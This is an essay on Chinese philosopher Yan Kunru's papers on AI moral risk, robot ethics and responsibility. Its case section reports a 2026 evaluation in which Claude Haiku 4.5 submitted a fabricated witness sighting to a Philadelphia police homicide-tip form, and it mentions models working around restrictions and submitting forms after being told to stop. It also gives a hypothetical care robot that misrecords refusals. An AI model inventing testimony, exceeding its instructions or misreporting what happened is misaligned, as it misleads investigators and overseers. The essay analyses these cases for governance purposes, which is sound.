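# Yan Kunru on the Moral Risks of Artificial Intelligence and How to Avoid Them

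## Yan Kunru's papers on AI risk and the terms they use

Yan Kunru (闫坤如, born 1977) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence. In papers from 2018 onwards, she examined two common questions in AI ethics: what wrong or harm can come from building and using intelligent machines, and which people or institutions should prevent it. She was a professor at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou when the first of these papers appeared.

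Her work belongs to a literature that grew quickly in China after July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. Much of that literature has a practical aim. Du (2022), in *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Prevention*, gave such research the goals of clarifying the ethical risks, taking flexible and effective measures against them, and providing ethical support for the technology's development. On that view, ethicists work alongside engineers, and preventing harm is part of making AI succeed.

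### Career

Yan studied logic before turning to AI. She studied philosophy at Hebei University from 1996 to 2000, logic at Wuhan University until 2003, and the philosophy of science and technology at Zhongshan University (Sun Yat-sen University in English) until 2006. The South China University of Technology staff page that gives these dates, *Yan Kunru* (2016), already lists her as a professor. She taught subjects including analytical philosophy, the sociology of science, public relations and pay administration.

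In 2018 and 2019 Yan held a post in the university's School of Marxism. Schools of Marxism teach the compulsory political theory courses at Chinese universities. They also often employ philosophers of science, because the field developed in China under the name "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), a phrase from Friedrich Engels. Yan taught a course of that name. By 2024 she had moved to the School of Philosophy and Social Development at South China Normal University, also in Guangzhou.

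Two other scholars with the same surname write on similar subjects, and they are easy to confuse with Yan Kunru when searching in English for "Yan" and "AI ethics". One is Yan Ruifeng (闫瑞峰). The other is Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, an expert adviser on *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on risk in an age of superintelligence.

### The papers

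Yan and Ma (2018), in *Ethical Problem of Artificial Intelligence and Its Protocol Path*, asked what ethical problems AI may bring and how to regulate them. (The "protocol path" of the official English title stands for 规约之径, roughly "the way to regulate them".) Ma Shaoqing worked in the same School of Marxism, and Yan was the corresponding author. In their abstract, they say that AI can promote social development and human progress, and has already changed how people produce things and how they think. They then warn that AI, as a disruptive technology, may widen the gap between rich and poor, pollute the environment, set off conflicts over responsibility and spread risk more widely through society. For remedies, they look to the conduct of designers and users, professional ethics and the law.

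The first two harms on that list fall on a whole society. A widening wealth gap has no single victim and perhaps no single culprit, so it does not easily fit the everyday idea of wrongdoing, in which one person injures another. The abstract does not explain how AI would widen the gap or cause the pollution, but it turns next to conflicts over responsibility, which one would expect when many people contribute to a harm and none of them intends it.

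A year later, Yan (2019) addressed responsibility directly in *Robot Ethics*. In the subtitle, she asks whether robot ethics is the ethics of machines or of human beings, and in her account people are responsible. The paper focuses on concepts, and Yan argues in its abstract that clarifying them matters for research on both kinds of ethics. Her training in logic may have influenced this approach.

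Yan's later paper *Reflection on Education of Science & Technology Ethics in the Age of Digital and AI* (2024) addressed a wider subject, how China teaches the ethics of science and technology. She proposed reforms to the field's place among the disciplines, its curriculum, the people it should reach, and the use of digital tools and AI in teaching it. The paper therefore treated AI both as part of the technological change that raises ethical questions and as a classroom aid.

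Education is still linked to the 2018 call for ethical conduct among AI professionals, because such a call achieves little unless somebody teaches them what it requires. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021) had also brought education into the discussion. Their *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, an analysis of AI's ethical problems from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Renmin University, put education reform first among its proposals for governing the technology, ahead of ethical norms, technical support, legal regulation and international cooperation.

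| Paper | Chinese title | Co-author | Journal | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Ma, July 2018 | 人工智能伦理问题及其规约之径 | Ma Shaoqing | *Journal of Northeastern University (Social Science)*, vol. 20, no. 4 | What ethical problems may AI cause, and how can people regulate them? |
| Yan, July 2019 | 机器人伦理学:机器的伦理学还是人的伦理学? | none | *Journal of Northeastern University (Social Science)*, vol. 21, no. 4 | Is robot ethics about machines or about people? |
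| Yan, 2024 | 数智时代科技伦理教育改革的思考 | none | *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, vol. 40, no. 3 | How should teaching in the ethics of science and technology change? |

The 2018 and 2019 papers are six and seven pages long. Each was the first article in its issue of the journal and appeared in the section on the philosophy of science and technology. The National Social Science Fund, the state fund for humanities and social science research, supported all three papers.

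### Moral risk, ethical risk and moral hazard

In Yan's subject, moral risk (道德风险) is the chance that making or using AI leads to moral wrong or harm. For example, a bank might let a program decide on loans, and the program might turn down a careful borrower because people from her district have often defaulted. She has done nothing to deserve the refusal and may have no way to learn the reason for it. The program has not malfunctioned, and its forecasts may even be accurate on average, so an engineer checking for faults could approve it. A philosopher would still want to know whether the bank had treated her fairly.

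Ethical risk (伦理风险) is a near-synonym of moral risk. Chinese usage tends to apply 道德, "moral", to people's conduct and character, and 伦理, "ethical", to the norms and relations between them, so ethical risk is the more common term for harm to social norms and relations. *Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance*, for instance, draws its cases from precision marketing on shopping platforms, self-driving vehicles and the automatic recommendation of media content, and analyses the risk under the headings of algorithms, data and applications. A recommendation system that shows each reader different news may alter how citizens argue with one another without wronging any reader in a way anyone could point to.

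In practice, writers do not keep the two terms separate. The China Center for Information Industry Development's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a policy study of AI's ethical risks, counts both direct violations of an individual's rights and unjust decisions about particular groups as ethical risks. The refused borrower's case would come under its heading of discrimination. The choice of word therefore matters little as long as a writer says what the harm is and who suffers it.

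Yan's wording is looser still. Neither compound appears in the titles, abstracts or keywords of the 2018 and 2019 papers. Yan and Ma use "risks" (风险) for inequality and pollution, and "ethical problems" (伦理问题) for conflicts over responsibility and the social spread of risk. Calling all of these moral risks is a convenience, though it seems a fair one because they offer a single set of remedies for the whole list. The abstract does not contain a fully developed theory of moral risk as a separate category.

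A more serious confusion comes from economics. Chinese economists use the same four characters, 道德风险, to translate "moral hazard", the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost. The standard example is insurance. Suppose a car worth 100,000 yuan has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year if it is parked on the street, and a 1 per cent chance if the owner rents a garage for 500 yuan. An uninsured owner benefits from renting the garage, because 500 yuan removes 1,000 yuan of expected loss. An owner whose insurer covers the full value saves nothing by renting it, so he leaves the car outside and the insurer bears the extra 1,000 yuan of expected loss.

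Moral hazard arises from incentives when one party chooses how much care to take and another pays for the losses, so it doesn't require anyone to lie or cheat. Moral risk in the philosopher's sense doesn't depend on who pays. The bank's program can wrong the borrower even if the bank bears all its own losses.

Moral hazard and moral risk can occur in the same case, which is one reason to keep the terms distinct. If the law made passengers pay for every crash of a self-driving car, the manufacturer would have less reason to test the software. The weaker incentive is moral hazard, and the greater chance that pedestrians will be injured is moral risk. Changing who pays would address the moral hazard and so reduce the moral risk, but pedestrians would still face some danger however the law divided the costs.

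### The 2017 plan and the Asilomar AI Principles

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), dated 8 July 2017, is chiefly a programme for building up research and industry. It also mentions "ethics" about fifteen times, according to Hou (2022), *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics research in China. The plan lists laws, regulations and ethical norms among the "safeguard measures" (保障措施) that the rest of the strategy relies on. The State Council set deadlines of 2020 for ethical norms and rules in some areas, 2025 for a first system of AI laws, norms and policies, and 2030 for a more complete one.

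In a 2019 report on AI's ethical risks, which Hou summarises, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state standards body, gave two reasons why the industrial plan included so much about ethics. One was concern about AI's effects on society. The other was that a system of ethical norms would help keep AI's development safe, reliable and controllable. Ethics in this sense is partly a means of control, and a scholar who in 2018 proposed ways to regulate AI was writing about something the government had just said it wanted.

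Hou dates the wave of Chinese papers on AI ethics to the second half of 2017. The journal received Yan and Ma's manuscript on 10 January 2018, six months after the plan. The timing suggests a connection, although their abstract does not mention the plan and Chinese philosophers were already writing about the subject before it. In 2016, Du Yanyong proposed three ways to make AI safer: design ethics into the products, limit the fields in which people use them, and limit how intelligent they become. Du reasoned that AI would bring unforeseeable risks even if it never surpassed human beings.

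Other contributors looked much further ahead. In an April 2018 article, which Hou also describes, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang separated AI's near dangers from its distant ones. The near dangers included unemployment, AI weapons and self-driving cars that must choose between a passenger and a pedestrian. The distant danger was a superintelligence able to invent language and reflect on its own system as a whole, and Zhao suggested building in a self-destruct program to guard against it. The abstract by Yan and Ma is more practical. Its examples are inequality and pollution, and a legislature or professional body could adopt its remedies.

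There was also disagreement over how hard to press for rules. Chen Xiaoping, who headed the ethics committee that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up in 2019, granted that scientists, companies and regulators did not yet understand the ethical problems well enough and lacked adequate norms for them. But in Chen's view, as Hou reports it, new industries always start with such problems, and only further development of the technology and the industry can solve them. Slowing the industry would therefore delay the solution. Yan and Ma, by contrast, write that "only" the regulation of designers and users, professional ethics and better law can effectively secure the safe use of intelligent machines. Chen too wanted ethical principles and detailed rules for applying them, so the positions are partly compatible, but they conflict where a rule would slow the industry.

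The foreign document closest to the 2018 paper is the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the paper's keywords. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published these twenty-three principles in 2017 after a conference at Asilomar in California. They are voluntary and cover the conduct of research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues such as AI systems that improve themselves. One is that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, which is relevant to the worry about rich and poor. Another is that the designers and builders of advanced AI have a stake in the moral consequences of its use and misuse, and a responsibility to shape them.

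The Chinese standards institute also consulted the Asilomar Principles for its 2019 report, together with ethical codes from the engineering association IEEE and from Japan's society for AI research, and arrived at two principles of its own. The first is that AI should serve the fundamental interests of humanity. The second, on responsibility, is that people should be able to explain, verify and predict algorithms, and that it should be clear who is accountable for a design. In 2018, Yan and Ma had already named protecting humanity's "fundamental interests" (根本利益) as a purpose of regulation, in nearly the same words as the first principle. The phrase is common in Chinese official prose, so the overlap is weak evidence that the institute borrowed from them.

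The Asilomar Principles appear only among the paper's keywords, and Yan and Ma do not say in the abstract which of them they accept. They want to regulate users as well as designers, while the Asilomar principle on responsibility names only designers and builders. They also call for laws, whereas the principles are a voluntary declaration by researchers.

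## The 2018 papers: where moral risks come from and how to avoid them

Yan and Ma do not list the sources of moral risk in their 2018 abstract, but four can be inferred from it: the disruptive technology (颠覆性技术) itself, its designers, its users and institutions. Rules for designers and users make sense only if both groups can cause harm, and the call for better laws and professional ethics suggests that Yan and Ma found the existing arrangements inadequate.

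### The harms they name

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a firm replaces eight clerks, each paid 100,000 yuan a year, with software that costs 300,000 yuan a year. Together the clerks lose 800,000 yuan a year until they find other work. Of that sum, 300,000 goes to the software's seller and 500,000 to the firm's owners. How far the gap widens across society depends on whether the clerks find better jobs, competitors force the firm to cut its prices, or the state taxes the gain. The software's designers control almost none of this, so a law on tax or employment would probably do more to limit the gap than a code of conduct for programmers.

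Pollution also builds up from many small contributions. Running AI systems takes electricity, and making and scrapping the hardware leaves waste, but no single use does noticeable damage. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a proposal for minimum safety limits on AI, Weng (2025) counts energy consumption among the risks that one generation may pass on to the next. If so, the people now buying and selling AI systems have little reason of their own to limit that consumption.

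In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng measured which values the public is sensitive to in AI. Transparency ranked first, followed by algorithmic fairness, the protection of jobs and the assignment of responsibility. Ecological imbalance attracted little attention. Yan and Ma's worries about inequality and responsibility are thus close to what the public already cares about. Public pressure is unlikely to lead to action on pollution, so somebody else would need to take it up.

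Their phrase for the third harm, 责任伦理冲突, officially translated as "ethical responsibility conflict", can be read in two ways. It may mean a dispute between parties over who should answer for an injury, as when a carmaker blames the driver and the driver blames the software. It may also mean a clash between one person's duties, as when an engineer's employer wants to release a product on Friday and the engineer knows it needs another month of testing. The engineer faces this conflict even if everyone agrees on who would be to blame for an accident. Law can settle the dispute between carmaker and driver, but the engineer needs professional standards that an employer cannot easily override.

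### Does "social enlargement" mean social amplification?

The last harm is the social enlargement of risk (风险的社会扩大). The phrase resembles the name of a theory, the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues put forward in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great alarm while others they rate as serious pass almost unnoticed. They argued that news media, public agencies, campaign groups and individuals pass on information about a hazard and make it seem more or less serious. People who react to this information may avoid a product, sue its maker or demand new rules, and the damage can spread to firms and places unconnected to the original event. A standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody directly but hardened opposition to nuclear power well beyond Pennsylvania.

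Chinese writers usually translate "amplification" in this theory as 放大 (magnification). Yan and Ma write 扩大 (expansion or extension). Their English abstract uses "social risk enlargement", and their keywords don't include the theory. They may still have had it in mind, since a philosopher of technology who studies risk would probably know it, but their wording isn't firm evidence of it.

If enlargement means that the harm reaches more people, for instance because thousands of banks use the same faulty loan program, better testing and limits on use would reduce it. If it means that public reaction magnifies a small harm, prompt and honest disclosure matters more. Yan and Ma propose controls on designers and users, which suits the first meaning.

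### The measures and what each could do

Yan and Ma introduce their remedies with the construction 只有……才能, "only if … can". Strictly, this makes the remedies necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. The Chinese list also ends in 等, which often means "and so on", and the English version omits this. If the list is open, the claim is rather mild, since it says only that safety requires measures of this general kind, possibly along with other unnamed ones.

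The table matches the harms and measures to the four sources. This matching is an interpretation, and the abstract's only concrete examples are the wealth gap and pollution.

| Source | How it can produce harm | Harm from the abstract that fits | Measure from the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machines replace labour or consume resources on a large scale | Wealth gap, pollution | None aimed at the machine itself |
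| Designers | They choose a system's data, goals, limits and tests, and may choose badly | Conflicts over responsibility | Regulate designers' behaviour; promote professional ethics |
| Users | They apply a system carelessly, maliciously or where it does not work well | Conflicts over responsibility | Regulate users' behaviour |
| Institutions | Gaps in law or oversight let harm spread or leave victims without a remedy | Social enlargement of risk | Improve laws and regulations |

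The empty place in the first row is the most interesting part, because every measure in the abstract applies to people. Du Yanyong's proposed cap on machine intelligence, by contrast, would restrict the technology regardless of who used it. Yan and Ma could reply that laws are addressed to people, and that any cap would in practice be a rule for designers. That seems right, but it means their approach depends on someone foreseeing what a machine will do, or at least noticing quickly when it goes wrong.

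### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident from 2026 shows how the four sources of moral risk work. Yan and Ma wrote eight years earlier, so the analysis here is not theirs.

On 18 July 2026 the American company Anthropic was testing its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude submitted the page's form with a message from a witness who did not exist. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the message, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and named a real street from the case page. A spam filter caught the notification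 email, and no detective saw the tip.

**Technology.** Claude made up a first-person sighting in a murder case and submitted it as a tip in Philadelphia, where a false statement could do damage. According to Novaknown, Anthropic said Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed that month to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic's rules for the test barred logins, new accounts, purchases and the entry of personal data, and told Claude not to "submit anything destructive", but they didn't plainly forbid sending a form. Claude left the name and contact fields blank, which is consistent with following the rule on personal data. It seems not to have recognised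 that a made-up sighting in a murder case is destructive.

**Designers.** Anthropic's staff trained the model, wrote those rules and connected the test to the live internet. Because the sites were selected at random, the staff could not know which ones the model would visit, but they could have known that some would have forms that reach real people. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's findings, reports that Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating targets, permitted actions and network limits clearly.

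The user is hard to identify, but the best candidate is again Anthropic, since its staff set the model to work. No customer had asked for anything. The police received the output but had not chosen to use Claude, and may not have known that such a test existed.

**Institutions.** Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it thought less risky until last. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip; CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Institutions also limited the harm, through the filter and a police rule that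 a person must review tips before acting on them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company has found of this and three related kinds "had minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true of the Philadelphia investigation, although it was the police's precautions that limited the impact. The public reaction was much larger than the direct damage, and included a police statement, national news coverage and a company briefing to the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. If Yan and Ma did mean amplification in Kasperson's sense, this would be a good example.

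### Which measure would have prevented it?

A rule requiring designers to keep such tests off the live internet would have prevented the tip. Anthropic has since adopted this rule, turning off live access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. One drawback is that a model that behaves well on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones. The rule also doesn't cover customers' use of Claude on the real internet, where they give it vague tasks every day. For those cases, Anthropic relies on several layers of protection, including further training and classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's activity.

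Regulating users looks weaker. The obvious rule, telling the model not to send any forms, would have made a false tip less likely but not impossible. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, and several times the model submitted the form anyway, expecting another confirmation page. The instruction would have worked better with a technical block on outgoing submissions, but the block would then have provided most of the protection.

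Professional ethics might have led someone to ask, before the test began, who would receive what the model typed. It is more clearly relevant to what happened after 28 September. Anthropic stopped the test process that day and added a further check for future tests, but the police did not learn for another nine days that their records contained a false statement. An engineer with a firm professional duty to warn affected people could have pressed for an immediate phone call, with the technical details to follow.

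A law giving companies three days to notify anyone their systems had misled would have helped only slightly. It would have cut the nine days to three, so the police would have learned of the tip after 75 days instead of 81. Only a duty to check test records promptly would have shortened the first 72 days. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reported that a White House task force later demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Such a deadline can only sensibly run from discovery, so a company that checks its records late could comply and still leave victims uninformed for months.

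### Problems with the fourfold scheme

The four sources are somewhat hard to separate in the Philadelphia case, most obviously because Anthropic appears under all of them. It made the technology, designed the test, acted as the user and ran the review that found the tip late. Even the model's own conduct goes back to training that the company chose. One could fairly ask what is gained by distinguishing four sources when the same company is behind each.

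The best reply is that the sources are roles, and that one organisation can hold several, each with its own duty. As the model's designer, Anthropic should train it not to invent testimony. As the user, it should choose suitable websites, and as an institution it should read its records in time. Fixing one of these faults would not fix the others. On this view the scheme is a checklist for an investigation, and overlap does little harm, since an investigator who finds the same fault twice loses only a few minutes. Overlap would matter more if a legislature used the four headings to divide up fines.

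The scheme is least helpful for dividing blame. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" a particular act. In Philadelphia, there would have been no tip without both the live connection and the model's readiness to invent a witness, and a clear ban on forms might also have prevented it. The test therefore identifies several causes but does not rank them. One company was behind all of these, so the Philadelphia police at least knew whom to complain to. If three different firms had supplied the model, the browsing software and the task, each could truthfully have said that the others might have prevented the tip.

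In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, Luo and Li suggest an approach that could help with such cases. They combine value-sensitive design, which means building a technology around the values of the people it affects, with responses throughout the process and governance shared among several parties. Under this approach, the three firms would agree beforehand which of them limits access to the model, which monitors it while it runs and which warns outsiders. Each would then answer for its own task, and nobody would have to calculate shares of blame for the whole event. Without such an agreement, shared governance could make matters worse, because every party could assume that another was watching. Yan and Ma's call for better law is relevant because a law could require the agreement.

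It is also unclear whether anyone could check that people had carried out the measures. An inspector can find out whether a company connected a test to the internet, but would find it much harder to establish whether a profession has "promoted" ethics, or how much promotion would be enough. Shen (2024), in *论软法的实施机制*, a study of how non-binding rules take effect, finds that AI ethics norms suffer from an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字), partly because they are voluntary, abstract, vague, scattered and overlapping, and because companies have too little motive to follow them. The ban on submitting "anything destructive" was a norm of this kind on a very small scale. A program could have enforced a ban on submitting forms, but applying the word "destructive" took judgement, and the model's judgement was poor.

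Weng proposes measures that might be easier to check, including safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundancy, so that one failure does not become an accident. For a test like Anthropic's, the threshold could be zero live forms sent without a person's approval. Planning for the worst case would mean assuming that any random website might belong to a hospital or a police force. In July 2026 the only barriers that worked were in Philadelphia, so redundancy would require a second barrier on the company's side.

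In Yan and Ma's defence, a single-paragraph abstract has little room for thresholds, and general norms can cover cases that precise rules miss. Anthropic's specific bans covered logins and purchases but not forms. Only the vague rule about destructive submissions came close to covering the actual problem, and a sensible person would have understood it. Shen also thinks soft norms are worth keeping, because people can adapt them quickly and apply them across borders. Shen looks to organisational arrangements, outside pressure, incentives, technical methods, benchmarks and links with binding law to give them effect. A company could, for example, keep the general rule, add a specific ban each time an incident exposes a gap, and have an outside auditor check the bans against its logs.

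## The 2019 paper: who answers for what a machine does

Every measure that Yan and Ma proposed in 2018 applies to people, and so rests on the assumption that people answer for what machines do. Yan takes up that assumption in her 2019 paper. She says scholars disagree about the question in the paper's title, and she answers it by separating two fields, a division she credits to foreign scholars.

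Yan first distinguishes robot ethics from machine ethics by subject. Robot ethics concerns how people design, handle and treat robots, while machine ethics concerns how machines can behave morally towards people. She then distinguishes them by responsibility, which falls on people in robot ethics and on machines in machine ethics. She accepts that the two fields are connected.

### One robot, two sets of questions

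Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that brings residents their medication and tells a nurse when somebody refuses it. A resident refuses her heart medication and asks the robot not to tell anyone. Machine ethics covers whether the robot should respect her wish, try to persuade her or alert the nurse. Robot ethics includes whether the home should have given a machine this job at all, what the makers should let it record, how the staff should treat it and what happens to its records when the home scraps it.

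Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, complains that work on healthcare robots mostly deals with controlling what the machines decide and do, and neglects how people should respond to them. Gunkel is partly concerned with whether robots have rights. Yan's word "treat" allows for that question, but people can also have duties about a robot without owing it anything. For example, a carer who kicks a robot in front of frightened residents does wrong even if the robot feels nothing.

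Yan's two divisions sometimes classify the same case differently. If the makers decide in advance how the robot will react to a refusal, the case belongs to machine ethics because it concerns the machine's behaviour, but to robot ethics because the makers answer for the decision. Much practical work on well-behaved machines is mixed in this way, since engineers who write rules for a robot rarely suppose that the robot will answer for following them. The distinction is probably more useful for asking whose conduct is at issue in each case, and who answers for it, than for separating two fields.

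Other scholars also use the names differently. Okamoto (2013), in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学*, a Japanese paper on the "two ethics" of robot development, divides robot ethics into two branches. One covers the social impact of robots such as autonomous weapons, and the other covers how an artefact could become a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*, credits robot ethics with extending moral agency to social robots that have moral functions, so in Yang's usage the responsible party in robot ethics is not always a person.

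A definition therefore cannot settle the dispute. If robot ethics holds people responsible by definition, the question in Yan's title has an easy answer, but the nursing home still doesn't know whether its robot could be to blame. Answering that requires a separate argument about what machines are.

### What robot ethics has to examine

Yan holds that robots can develop ethically only if people analyse their own ethical stance towards robots, the approaches used in robot ethics research, and the institutional safeguards. Her abstract gives no detail on any of these, but other Chinese work shows what they might involve.

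People may not see a robot simply as a person or a tool. Hou reports an experiment with Jiajia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China. According to Chen Xiaoping, the participants never mistook Jiajia for a human, but they felt that it was neither a person nor a thing. Dai Yibin, another scholar in Hou's survey, denies that robots can be moral agents, because they have no mental states. But Dai thinks a robot might become a moral patient, a being to whom others owe consideration, if it had mastered language and engaged actively with people, as a care robot might. How people see a robot also matters for safety, because a resident who regards it as a friend may tell it things she hides from the nurse, and its makers ought to plan for that.

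Research approaches affect which dangers people notice. A researcher who starts from rights would ask whether the resident agreed to let the robot record her, and one who starts from consequences would count missed doses. On institutions, Duan Weiwen, also covered in Hou's survey, wants to separate responsibility for controlling an artificial agent from responsibility for designing it. In the nursing home, the manager who sets the alert level is responsible for control, and the manufacturer is responsible for design.

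If humans are responsible for what the robot does, whoever answers for it must be able to see what it has done and stop it. If only the manufacturer can change the settings, the manager is responsible for something she cannot control, and threatening her with a fine will not make anyone safer. The home would need readable records, an off switch and a named person on each shift with the authority to use it.

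### Could the machine itself be responsible?

The simplest argument for machine moral agency is that a robot counts as a moral agent if it acts as well as a human being does, whatever goes on inside it. Ho (2020) explains in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* how this leads to "moral anthropomorphism", the view that any moral rule for people applies equally to robots. Wu Tongli, cited in Hou's survey, argues that an AI able to judge a situation independently and adjust its rules has real autonomy, so people should recognise it as a moral subject. An attraction of judging by behaviour is that observers can check it, whereas nobody has direct access to another being's experience.

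According to Hou, Liu Yongan replies that present AI lacks phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, and that without a first-person point of view it can neither reflect on itself nor empathise. Ho objects on different grounds, arguing that a robot is not a person and cannot take part in personal relationships, so it should face stricter limits than people do on paternalism (overriding someone's wishes for her own good). An old friend may nag the resident about her tablets, but on Ho's view a robot has less licence to do so, even in the same words.

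*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026), from a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, makes a Marxist case against machine agency. It argues that people acquire intentions, values and social responsibility through material production, in which they transform the world and themselves. AI is a product of that activity. Algorithms and data determine what it does, and it takes no part in the social relations in which moral feeling develops. The paper also warns that if AI were called a moral subject, people would surrender their own judgement, and blaming machines would hide who holds power.

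The warning is more persuasive than the theory behind it. A reader who doubts that morality comes from productive labour has little reason to accept the first argument, and a determinist would say that causes outside our control determine human choices too. But even a reader who rejects the theory can see why a nursing home might like to blame its robot. If the home had cut its night staff from three nurses to one, talk of a "robot error" would draw attention away from the decision that left nobody to notice the missed tablets.

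Some psychological evidence supports this worry. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制*, review findings that people judge immoral decisions by AI less severely than those by humans, feel less anger about them and want less punishment. The review attributes this mainly to a belief that AI is less able to act and feel. One of its remedies is to make AI seem more human, which strengthens the moral reaction. That could backfire if people then direct their anger at the robot and forget the manufacturer.

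Part of the disagreement is verbal. The Chinese word 主体 means both "subject" and "agent", and it also appears in Yan's term for a responsible party (责任主体). Courts routinely hold companies liable even though companies have no consciousness. Liu Yongan's argument therefore counts against the claim that a robot deserves blame, but not against a law that makes the robot a liable party with its own insurance fund. But people would have to pay into that fund, and it might cap what the robot's makers owe unless the law also kept them liable for anything the fund didn't cover.

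### Designing machines to act morally

People can stay responsible and still try to make machines behave well. Ethically aligned design (合乎伦理设计) means building AI so that its behaviour accords with human moral principles. One way is to write the principles in from the start. JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian Robotic Ethics", which Hou discusses at length, gives robots three rules:

1. Fulfil the assigned role (忠, loyalty).
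2. Where there are other options, don't do what would cause people the greatest displeasure (恕, reciprocity).
3. Within those limits, help people to improve morally and refuse to help with wrongdoing (仁, humanity).

Under the first rule, the care robot would report the refused tablet, because reporting is its job. Fang Xudong objects that putting the role first could make a robot morally indifferent, and cites the philosopher Mencius, who thought anyone would feel alarm at seeing a small child about to fall into a well. A robot whose only duties concern tablets might roll past a resident lying on the floor. The makers could add responding to falls to its role, but only if they anticipated that residents might fall.

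In *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能*, Wang Liang regards this as a general weakness of "top-down" design, which starts from a chosen moral theory. Real situations are too complex for algorithms based on duty or on the greatest total benefit. Wang Liang prefers a "bottom-up" method in which machines learn from virtuous examples, much as machine-learning systems already learn from data.

Wang Zijun and Chen Duowen (2025) raise a deeper objection in *From "Accord with Ethical Design" to "Start from Ethical Design"*. They argue that design that accords with morality (合乎道德设计) only puts human morality inside a machine, and that it runs into ontological, epistemological and value problems. Their abstract does not explain these problems, but the care robot suggests a possible reading. The ontological problem might be that a robot following a reporting rule has no morality of its own, only its makers'. The epistemological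 problem might be that the makers cannot foresee every situation, as with the resident on the floor. The value problem might be whose principles to use. Wang Tianen, in Hou's survey, points out that people struggle to decide which values to hold themselves, let alone which to give AI.

Wang and Chen's alternative is design *from* morality (出于道德设计), and the wording recalls Kant. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating is bad for business acts in accord with duty but not from duty. Wang and Chen want designers to build in moral foundations (道德根基) from which AI could develop its own morality. They would keep human rules, because they expect inner and outer morality to complement each other in preventing misconduct.

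The combination is sensible in principle, since the robot's own judgement could cover the fall that the rules omit, and a fixed rule could catch bad judgement about tablets. The weak point is that human designers would have to choose the foundation, so the complaint about borrowed human morality seems to apply to it too. A foundation would also be harder to test than a rule. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the robot reports ten staged refusals, but a robot relying on its foundation might behave well in the test and unexpectedly a year later.

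Xie (2024), in *Whether the machine subject moral consciousness can be generated*, is more doubtful that machines can have an inner morality, arguing that moral consciousness depends on organic life and a sense of beauty, which machines cannot simulate. If Xie is right, Wang and Chen's AI would never have a morality of its own in the full sense. It might still behave reliably, which matters most to the resident.

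### When nobody foresaw the harm

The hardest cases for human responsibility come when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the makers trained the care robot to keep residents content, and the home asked for alerts only after a clear refusal. The robot learns that residents get upset when a nurse arrives, so it starts to record "later" when it should record "no". The resident misses her heart tablets for nine days and ends up in hospital. Neither the makers nor the home foresaw how their choices would combine.

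Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. A learning machine's makers and operators may be unable to predict or control its behaviour well enough to deserve blame, and the machine itself seems unsuitable to blame. *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from Shanghai University, considers two ways to close the gap. "New instrumentalism" treats intelligent machines as humanity's slaves, which would make their masters answerable, while supporters of machine ethics tend to give the machines moral agency. The paper finds many difficulties in both and recommends a hybrid. This hybrid extends moral agency to other people and to nonhuman entities, and assigns responsibility to every party connected with the machine.

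That describes the nursing home well, because the makers' training, the home's setting and the robot's learning together caused the harm. It is less helpful for dividing the hospital bill. If the bill is 90,000 yuan, "every party" could mean that the makers and the home pay 45,000 each, or that one pays 80,000 and the other 10,000. The robot has no money, so people would have to pay any share assigned to it.

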